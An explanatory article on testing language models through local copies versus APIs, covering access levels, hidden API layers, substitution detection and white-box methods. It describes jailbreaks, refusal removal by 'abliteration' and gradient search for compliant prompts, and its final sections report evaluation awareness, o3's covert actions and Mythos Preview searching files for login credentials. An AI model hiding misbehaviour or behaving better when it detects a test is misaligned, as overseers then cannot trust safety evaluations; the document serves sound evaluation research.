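# Testing large language models on a local copy and through remote access

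## What is local testing, and how does it differ from testing through an API?

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. Almost all of its ability lies in its weights, the billions of numbers (more than a trillion in the biggest models) that training adjusted until the model predicted text well. Anyone with the weights, a fairly small amount of code and a machine with enough memory can run the model. Governments, academic groups and specialist firms test what these models can do, such as writing working attacks on flawed software, and how reliably they refuse to do it.

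Testers outside the company that built a model can test it locally or remotely. In local testing, they have a copy of the model's weights and run it on hardware they control. This hardware can be a rented server in another country, as long as the testers decide what runs on it. In remote testing, the developer or a hosting company runs the model on its own machines, and the testers' software sends prompts and receives replies through an application programming interface (API).

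Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models can be tested on a local copy or through remote access. Outsiders can test closed models only remotely. According to *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), they do so through the developer's website or API, on terms that the developer sets and oversees.

### One prompt, from text to reply

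Suppose a tester asks a model how to pick a lock, to see whether it will explain. Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. The model then looks up each token in its weights and replaces it with a long list of numbers, called the token's embedding.

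These lists pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens. Each layer combines the incoming numbers with its own weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change with the prompt, and the software discards them as it runs unless it is set to keep them.

Out of the last layer comes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities:

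$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of token more random as it increases. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. Many current models write out a chain of thought (reasoning text that precedes the answer) in the same way.

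An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which of these quantities a tester can see. Suppose the reply can realistically open with only three tokens: "Sorry", with a logit of 5, "Locks", with 3, and "Sure", with 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A tester who sees only text and asks the question twenty times has roughly a 73% chance of never seeing a reply that starts with "Sure". A tester who sees the logits can calculate the 1.6% after a single run. The opening word does not determine the rest of the reply, so a real test would follow each continuation further. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, make the general point that logits or log-probabilities let evaluators estimate directly how a model's performance is distributed, instead of sampling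 repeatedly.

Gradients measure how much a quantity chosen by the tester, such as the log-probability of "Sure", would change if any one number in the model's computation changed slightly. The software calculates them by working backwards through the layers, a step that isn't needed to produce a reply. For a single weight $w$, the gradient is $\partial \log p_{\text{Sure}} / \partial w$. Developers use gradients in training to decide which way to move each weight. A tester can instead compute them for the prompt's embeddings and use them to search for wording that gets the model to comply.

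Through an ordinary API, the tester sees only the prompt and the reply, and sometimes the chain of thought. The tester may not even see the full prompt, because operators commonly put their own instructions before the user's text. A tester who has the weights can record every activation and logit and compute gradients. They can also edit a weight, overwrite an activation halfway through a run, or change the rule that picks the next token.

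### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for these differences come from software security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. With black-box access, a tester can only design inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities of the sampled tokens or some of the activations. White-box access is unrestricted. The tester can see the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data of the tester's choosing.

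Casper and colleagues added two categories. A tester with "de facto white-box" access can run any white-box procedure on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers related materials, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. It is independent of the other kinds of access. Someone who downloads a model from the internet has full white-box access but may know almost nothing about its training data.

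The boundaries between these kinds of access are not fixed. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while the 2024 paper allowed it only from de facto white-box access upwards. Charnock and colleagues also count as black-box several kinds of access that the public doesn't get: versions of the model without harmlessness training, raw chains of thought, and safety filters that the tester can turn off. Readers of a test result therefore need to know what access the tester had, because two testers can both truthfully report black-box access when one used the public product and the other used a version without harmlessness training and could read its raw chains of thought.

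Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box evidence because it can prove that a model is able to produce a dangerous reply but not that it is unable to, since there are far too many possible prompts to test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on black-box testing and argues that it should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited and its results are faithful to how that system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum leaves room for other tests. However, the results are faithful only to the system the tester actually queried. The developer's public service may respond differently from a local copy because it has added instructions and filters.

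### Where the model runs, and what the tester sees

The access levels describe how much of a model the tester can see, not whose machines it runs on. The two are easily confused because they tend to go together in practice. Miller and colleagues reviewed 137 research papers that used closed models and found that the researchers did almost nothing but prompt them. Most work on model internals used open-weight models.

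Where a model runs matters even to a tester who never looks at its activations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can host open-weight models privately, with no data going back to the provider, and that no provider can change or withdraw the model they are using. Private hosting helps testers keep their questions secret, and an unchanged model helps anyone who wants to repeat a test a year later. Miller and colleagues point out that when a developer retires an old version of a closed model, nobody can replicate findings based on it.

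The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used both locations in a single study. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with American and other Chinese models. CAISI queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud-based APIs. For the Z.ai and DeepSeek models it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent nothing to Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own APIs, or to other companies hosting those models, and it cautions that tests run there might come out differently, above all on security and safeguards. (The centre has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* mentions.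 It has also stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report, El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*.)

What CAISI did with its local copies was prompt them. It set them benchmark problems, tried known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and attacked them with planted instructions while they worked as agents. All of that is black-box work, on a model whose every weight CAISI held. With location and visibility kept apart, there are four combinations:

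| | Tester sees prompts and replies | Tester also sees internals |
|---|---|---|
| **Model runs on hardware the tester controls** | CAISI prompting GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers | Researchers examining the activations of downloaded models, as in studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed |
| **Model runs on the developer's or a host's hardware** | CAISI prompting OpenAI and Anthropic models through APIs | A research API that exposes activations but not the weights, as Casper and colleagues propose |

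The bottom right cell, de facto white-box access, is the least familiar. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, it allows everything that white-box access does, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning, except copying the weights. They cite one narrow working example, OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which let customers change weights they never saw. In a more general design, the tester would develop an experiment on a complete mock version of the model, then submit it for the developer to run on the real one.

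Casper and colleagues warn that exposing certain internal values, such as the product of the weights and the activations feeding into them, may let a tester reconstruct the weights. They consider it an open problem to design an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure. Developers can also give testers access to internals through secure enclaves or by having evaluators work inside the company. In principle, then, a tester can get white-box evidence without a copy if the developer agrees and builds the means to provide it.

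### How a tester comes to hold a copy

The developer has nearly always published the weights, so the tester downloads the files, accepts the licence and needs no further permission. Miller and colleagues use a definition of open source that requires open weights, open code, adequately documented training data and a licence to use, study, modify and share the model freely. Many open-weight models don't meet this definition because they come without the training code or any documentation of the data.

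A developer may release a model's weights some time after launching it, so early testers may have to start without a local copy. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, on 23 July, AISI and CAISI published joint results. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), explains that they ran only a selective set of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. AISI said that it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*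 reports.

The alternative is a private transfer, in which a developer gives a tester the weights of a closed model under an agreement. Documented cases for outside testing are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that transfers never happen, because little of the contracting is public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and that developers who grant deeper access do so through custom contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Published proposals also tend to avoid transfers. The safeguards that Casper and colleagues recommend, from research APIs to secure rooms on the developer's premises, are meant to let the weights stay on the developer's servers.

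### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A refusal to answer the lock-picking question can come from a model-level or a system-level safeguard. At the model level, developers train the model to decline certain requests, and this behaviour is part of the weights, so every copy has it. At the system level, an operator screens prompts and replies with classifiers, monitors for patterns of misuse, and bans offending accounts. AISI explains that system-level safeguards depend on controlling access to the model, so developers cannot impose them on everyone who has downloaded the weights. Downloaded copies keep the trained refusals, but AISI adds that people with the weights can often reverse them easily. One method, "abliteration", suppresses the internal pattern associated with refusing.

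A refusal through an API may come from the model or from a filter, and a tester with black-box access cannot study the filter separately from the rest of the system. A refusal from a local copy with nothing added comes from the model, but testing that copy does not show how well the filters on the developer's own service work.

In its assessment, CAISI chose safeguard settings to suit what each test measured. The capability tests were meant to find the most that each model could do, so CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5 and of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 without the system-level safeguards that are enabled in the public versions. For the tests of safeguards and security, it ran GPT-5.5 and several Opus models with the protections that the public encounters. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 with no added filters, as they would run for somebody hosting them privately.

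This is a sensible way to compare what someone trying to misuse each model would face. It also means that when an American model blocked more requests than GLM-5.2, the cause could be its training, its filters or both. Model-level safeguards stayed active throughout. CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound because they measure how easily someone can misuse the model through prompting alone, and anyone with the weights can go further. CAISI also had the weights, but it did not test a version with the refusals removed.

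## What does an API hide from the tester?

When a tester sends the lock-picking question to a hosted model, the operator's software handles both the question and the model's reply. The software may add instructions, block the question, send it to a different model or trim the reply. The tester sees only the final reply and has to infer which of these steps shaped it.

### Between the question and the model

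The system prompt, which contains the operator's own instructions, typically covers things like tone and what to decline. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) notes that companies hosting other developers' models also add default system prompts, usually without documenting them. If the hidden instructions tell the model to be wary of anything that resembles burglary, the tester will report that the model is cautious, although the same weights might answer freely for another operator.

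Operators can also change the system prompt overnight. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions in 2025. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Anyone who tested Grok on X during those incidents measured the effects of the modified prompt along with the model.

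A tester who attributes a filter's refusal to the model's training will expect the model to refuse wherever its weights run, but the filter runs only on the operator's service. Filters also distort capability tests, because a blocked answer to a chemistry question scores zero, just as a wrong answer does. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards on a public service can obscure the upper limit of what a model can do.

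The tester names a model in the request, but the operator decides which model answers. For example, Chauvin and colleagues note that a host might switch to lighter models at peak times or serve different variants depending on the question. A service may also keep a fallback model for requests that the first model can't or won't handle. If the operator doesn't announce the switch, the tester attributes the substitute's mistakes to the named model. A fallback that takes over on dangerous topics would be especially misleading, because scores would drop on exactly the questions that matter in a dangerous-capability test, and the pattern would look like a gap in the main model's knowledge.

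### Between the model and the reply

The host also decides how to run the model. It may store the weights in fewer bits than the developer's published version uses, and a tester who doesn't know this may report the resulting loss of accuracy as a weakness of the model. The host chooses the default sampling settings too, such as the temperature and any penalty on words that have already appeared. TokenRhythm found one developer applying such a penalty on its own service, so even the official API may not return what the weights alone would produce.

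Many services withhold the chain of thought or return only a summary. If a model fails a hacking task, its full reasoning might show that it tried and got stuck, that it judged the task harmful and gave up without saying so, or that it recognised the exercise as a test. Only the first is evidence that the model lacks the skill, and a summary can leave out the sentence that shows which one happened. Charnock and colleagues also argue that evaluators should get the chain of thought, because it helps them tell refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit. Hosts can hide the reasoning of open-weight models too. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could not apply their monitoring method to OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock because the service left the reasoning out of its replies.

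APIs provide logits even less often. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to every endpoint (a particular model at a particular host) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 hosting companies. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Without log-probabilities, a tester can wrongly conclude that a model never does something it does rarely, such as opening a reply with "Sure". Developers have a reason to withhold these numbers. Charnock and colleagues note that people can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

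### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

For an open-weight model, a tester can check the host's claim by comparing its replies with those of the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The tester picks a set of prompts and collects replies to each one from the service and from a reference copy, using the same sampling settings. The test then measures how far apart the two sets of replies are:

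$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,s)]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are two replies from the reference copy, $s$ and $s'$ are two replies from the service, $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pairs. If the service and the reference produce the same distribution of replies, a pair with one reply from each agrees as often as a pair from a single source, and $D$ is zero. If the distributions differ, these mixed pairs agree less often than same-source pairs do on average, and $D$ rises.

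We can reuse the lock-picking example by keeping only the first word of each reply. The reference copy opens with "Sorry", "Locks" or "Sure" with probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Suppose a host's version gives 70%, 25% and 5%. Two replies from the reference copy agree 76.6% of the time, two from the host's version agree 55.5% of the time, and one from each agree 63.7% of the time. $D$ is therefore 0.766 + 0.555 − 2 × 0.637, or about 0.047.

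Even two samples from the same model will differ somewhat by chance. To find out how much, the tester draws both sets from the reference copy, computes the distance $D$ between them, and repeats this many times (Gao and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions). If fewer than 5% of these same-model comparisons give a distance at least as large as the one between the service and the reference copy, the tester concludes that the service is running something different.

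Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves, such as storing the weights in fewer bits or watermarking the output. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, it detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It nearly always detected a swap to a different model, but it missed about a quarter of swaps between some pairs of closely related Llama models.

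In summer 2024 they ran it on 31 endpoints at nine companies selling access to four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights as faithful and failed an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven failed, including every one that Perplexity ran. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.)

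A tester cannot tell from a failed test what caused the failure or whether the service is worse. Perplexity's replies varied less than the reference copy's, but a sampling setting could cause this without any change to the weights. Across pairs of versions, the distance between the two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their coding scores.

### Partial substitution and resold access

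The 2024 count is out of date because hosts and models have both changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) makes the problem harder by also requiring an audit to keep working when the host takes countermeasures. A host could make detection difficult just by sending one request in ten to a cheaper model.

TokenRhythm built its test for that case. It also objects to comparing a service with a single reference, because honest hosts use different temperatures, penalties and default prompts, and a strict test will accuse some of them. Its method runs a local copy of the claimed model over each reply and measures how surprising that copy finds the text:

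$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For each token $t$, $s_t$ is its surprisal (minus the log of the probability that the local copy gave it), $H_t$ is the mean surprisal under the copy's distribution at that position, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. A host's unusual settings tend to shift $z$ for the whole batch, so the method picks the temperature that centers the scores on zero. A reply from another model tends to stand out at any temperature. The tester counts the replies with $z$ above 3 and compares the count with a threshold set by running the local copy under 16 to 19 settings that an honest host might use.

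On 26 endpoints that TokenRhythm classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% of replies coming from a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and set-up. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, never detected it. However, TokenRhythm compares its own product with its own adaptations of older tests, which were not built to find a few odd replies in a batch. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings, TokenRhythm's method never detected it at 10% of replies and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

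Both tests need the weights, so outsiders can't use them to check a closed model. But outsiders can compare a reseller with the official service, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often to people in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues.

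The team then tested 24 endpoints at three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which sends crafted prompts and matches the replies to known models. Three more gave replies that differed noticeably from the official ones. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores ranged from below the official figure to nearly twice that figure. A safety researcher using these services could therefore report that a model is safer than it is, or report an attack that fails on the official model. Zhang and colleagues caution that fingerprints are probabilistic and that their measurements cover only three resellers, which they chose partly for popularity.

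### Silent updates

A provider can also change a service without changing its name, which is a particular problem for before-and-after experiments. If a tester collects baseline replies on Monday, the provider updates the service on Wednesday, and the tester tries a new jailbreak on Thursday, the tester will attribute the update's effects to the jailbreak.

Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method cheaply detects changes to the model behind an API. Every hour, it sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back and records the log-probabilities. These vary between requests even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over batches of requests. In trials on small open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

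Researchers tracked 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They counted a shift only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, although they also made up most of the endpoints. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Some of the shifts may come from new hardware or software running the same weights, which the method cannot distinguish from a new model.

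The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues detects model changes without log-probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always get the same first token. But for some prompts, two tokens are practically tied, and the reply varies between them. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then favors one token. The researchers found such prompts by sending very short inputs three times each and keeping those that got different answers. They then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight.

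An API can hide a change of model from the tester. According to Together AI's public changelog, on 29 January the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. A tester who kept using the old name and didn't read the changelog would have published results for the wrong model.

At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one endpoint for changes every hour for a year costs about $0.14 with log-probabilities and $2.20 without them. Testers can therefore afford to run one of these monitors during any long evaluation and discard results that span a change.

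### The same weights at different hosts

Hosts that run the right model can still get very different scores from it. In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a set of competition mathematics problems through a range of hosts, 32 times on each, with reasoning effort set to "high". *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) records those scores and the new ones Artificial Analysis posted a few days later, after several hosts had made fixes.

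| Host | First scores | Scores on 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not shown |
| Google Vertex | not shown | 83.3% |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, which probably explains its result. An engineer at Azure confirmed that the problem there came from an old version of the serving software, which ignored the reasoning setting and ran every request at medium effort. Someone testing at high effort through Azure that week would have reported a medium-effort score as a high-effort one.

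A post in Epoch AI's newsletter describes a similar fault on another route, where Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI ran several open models through many hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and concluded that the choice of host is the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models. Many of the causes were unrelated to the model's ability. For example, some hosts cut replies off below their advertised length limit, returned empty answers or rejected requests because of rate limits. Hosts also served newer models noticeably worse than established ones, which is a problem for testers who want results soon after a release.

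Epoch AI scored failed requests as wrong answers in this comparison, which it doesn't do for its regular benchmark results, so a careful tester would see smaller gaps. Small gaps may also be noise. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs of one set-up varied about as much.

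Some developers now check the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests tool calls, the structured requests through which a model uses a search engine or runs code. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation, it sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's official API. In results from November 2025, the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 1,703 on Fireworks, or 13% fewer. All of these calls were correctly formed, so a check of the format alone would have found no difference. The model made 1,984 calls on Moonshot's faster "Turbo" service, so ordinary variation between Moonshot's own services looks much smaller than the gap with Fireworks.

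Moonshot's later verifier, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, adds mathematics problems that need long answers, because these expose memory bugs and losses from compressed weights that short tests miss. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before the public does.

### A developer's own faults

Even the developer's official service, the natural reference point, can have faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September of that year. The company attributes all three to infrastructure bugs and says it never lowers quality because of demand.

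The first error, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", meaning that a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to have follow-ups sent there too. One tester could have had a whole session degraded while another, using the same model name in the same hour, noticed nothing. The share also varied by access route, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock.

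Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third was a bug in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, and it could exclude the most likely next token from consideration. This bug came and went depending on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not catch the damage. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, the scores were noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but the company did not start investigating until late in the month. An outsider with one benchmark and no access to the servers would have had a much harder time detecting the problem. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

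### Testing the product, and lifting the layers

People who use a service get its filters, hidden instructions and routing along with the model, so a test of the product should leave them in place. Using the results to describe the weights alone, or the service a month later, can lead to errors. An open-weight model has no single product to test, since each host sells its own version. A useful report therefore gives the host, date, model version and settings. Zhang and colleagues also want researchers to disclose which endpoint they used and, where feasible, to verify it.

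The developer can remove most of the layers for a trusted tester who wants to measure what the model itself can do. It can switch off the filters, supply a version without refusal training, and return the raw chains of thought and log-probabilities that its servers already produce. Charnock and colleagues also recommend control over sampling settings, information about how the developer has configured the public service, and continued access to a model after a newer version replaces it. Continued access protects the tester from silent updates, provided the developer doesn't change the old version.

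Each concession carries some risk. A tester could misuse a model that never refuses, and leaked details of how the filters work would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of what testers do.

Special access has limits even when the developer is generous. The developer of an open-weight model can't remove the layers that other companies add when they host it. With a closed model, the tester has no reference weights and must rely on the developer's claim that the special version matches the one the public will get. Developers also can't disclose serving faults they don't know about.

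## What can a tester do with the weights that an API does not allow?

If a model refuses the lock-picking question every time, a tester using an API can reword the question and try again. A tester who has the weights can also investigate whether the model classifies the question as a test, whether that affects its answer, whether some untried wording would get an answer, and whether the model has the information needed to answer at all. Researchers have developed a method for investigating each of these.

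### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. It can show a tester that the model represents something that never appears in its replies. Testers especially want to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, because a model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use can pass a safety test without being safe. Asking the model directly doesn't work well. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that the question itself suggests a test, and that models' explanations don't always match the computation behind their behaviour.

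Nguyen and colleagues ran Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on a rented GPU and trained probes on pairs of texts that differ in one respect. In one such pair, a user asks whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and the answer is "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the model and recorded the activations at the answer in each of the 80 layers. For each layer, they averaged the activations from the "yes" texts, did the same for the "no" texts, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to a length of 1, is the probe $w$:

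$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}} \rVert} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w \cdot a_t$$

Here $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ are the two averages, and $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of a new prompt with $n$ tokens. The score $s$ measures how far the prompt's activations point in the probe's direction. If $s$ is above a threshold, the prompt counts as test-like.

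Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the "yes" texts average (3, 1) and the "no" texts average (0, −3). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $w$ = (0.6, 0.8). The "yes" average scores 2.6 and the "no" average −2.4, so the threshold halfway between them is 0.1. A new prompt with an average activation of (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as a test.

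The team trained 480 probes, one per layer for each of six sets of training texts. They chose one, from layer 23, for further work. It scored a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt 81.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The probe may be detecting something that merely goes along with tests. Benchmark questions tend to be tidy and full of formatting, and a classifier could score well using those features alone. Nguyen and colleagues checked some of these shortcuts. Sorting prompts by length scored 58.4%, counting special characters scored 59.8%, and a random direction in the same layer scored 51.7%. A probe trained on the difference between "yes" and "no" without any context scored 68.2%, so some of the main probe's success may have little to do with testing. The researchers also picked the best layer using the same dataset on which they report the main probe's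 81.6%, so that figure is probably slightly too high.

The probe's mistakes are hard to interpret. It flagged maths questions from real users as tests when they resembled benchmark problems. The probe may have picked up only the style of these questions, or it may have correctly detected that the model represents them as tests.

Even so, the probe is useful for designing evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to four existing sets of prompts for studying deception. It classified as test-like 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of a set called AI Liar. They suggest that AI Liar had the lowest share because its prompts are short and describe realistic situations. A test designer who has the weights can run this check before collecting any replies and rewrite the scenarios that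 look most artificial.

### Changing behaviour by steering

A probe can only show that information is present in the activations. The model may make no use of it. To find out whether it affects behaviour, a tester can change it during a run and see whether the replies change too. This is called steering, and in its simplest form it adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation at each token:

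$$a'_t = a_t + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. To remove the direction completely, the tester subtracts however much of it the activation contains:

$$a'_t = a_t - (w \cdot a_t)\,w$$

In the example with two numbers, the activation (2, 1) had a score of 2.0. Steering with $\alpha = -1$ turns it into (1.4, 0.2), which scores 1.0. Removing the direction gives (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. The remaining layers then run on the edited activation. The tester compares the replies with those from an unedited run.

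A large edit can damage the model by pushing the activations to values that no ordinary text would produce. The model may then write nonsense or behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the property. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes two precautions. Anthropic limited the strength of its edits to a tenth of the typical size of an activation, which was roughly the highest strength that kept garbled or otherwise unusual replies to a negligible level. It also repeated the experiments with directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". If these had changed the model's behaviour as much as the real directions did, the cause would have been the editing itself.

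Steering can also mislead a tester without damaging the model. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched the operating system's files for login credentials. Strengthening a direction associated with "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop searching, flag the task as unsafe and refuse to continue, rather than search more. Weakening the direction also reduced the searching, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. In other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour, while higher strengths led mostly to refusals. Anthropic thinks the direction represents both the idea of the forbidden act and a negative judgement of it. It therefore helps to strengthen and weaken a direction by several amounts and read the replies, because a count of bad actions at one strength could easily mislead a tester.

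### Evaluation awareness in o3 and Mythos Preview

Two sets of experiments have used edits of this kind to test whether evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports the first, on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Apollo, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, worked with OpenAI to measure how often o3 took covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that it concealed. When the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test from o3's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

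Removing and inserting the reasoning about a test had opposite effects, which a general disturbance from the editing would not explain. The editing might still have disturbed the model, since edited reasoning can differ from anything o3 would have written. Presumably the researchers removed the reasoning from runs in which o3 had mentioned a test and inserted it into runs in which it had not. If so, before editing, o3 misbehaved about half as often in the runs where it mentioned a test as in the others, and deleting the mention raised the rate almost exactly to that of the other runs. Apollo Research gives no margins of error in its post, so it is hard to say how reliable the exact figures are.

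This experiment edited text rather than activations. Anyone running a local copy of an open-weight model could do the same, because the tester controls every token the model continues from. Running it on o3 required OpenAI's cooperation because, as Apollo Research notes, ordinary black-box access doesn't let a tester edit the reasoning a model has generated.

Editing the chain of thought works only if the model writes its suspicion down. Anthropic looked for unwritten evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview using an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic applied it at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns in transcripts from automated audits, where a simulated user or operator tempts the model to misbehave. Anthropic first discarded the scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. A language model then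 judged whether the verbaliser's descriptions, or Mythos Preview's own text, contained signs of evaluation awareness.

In one scenario, Mythos Preview was playing a shopping assistant for a darknet market when a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused. Its reasoning dealt with nuclear proliferation and did not mention a test, but the verbaliser's descriptions of the same turns included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

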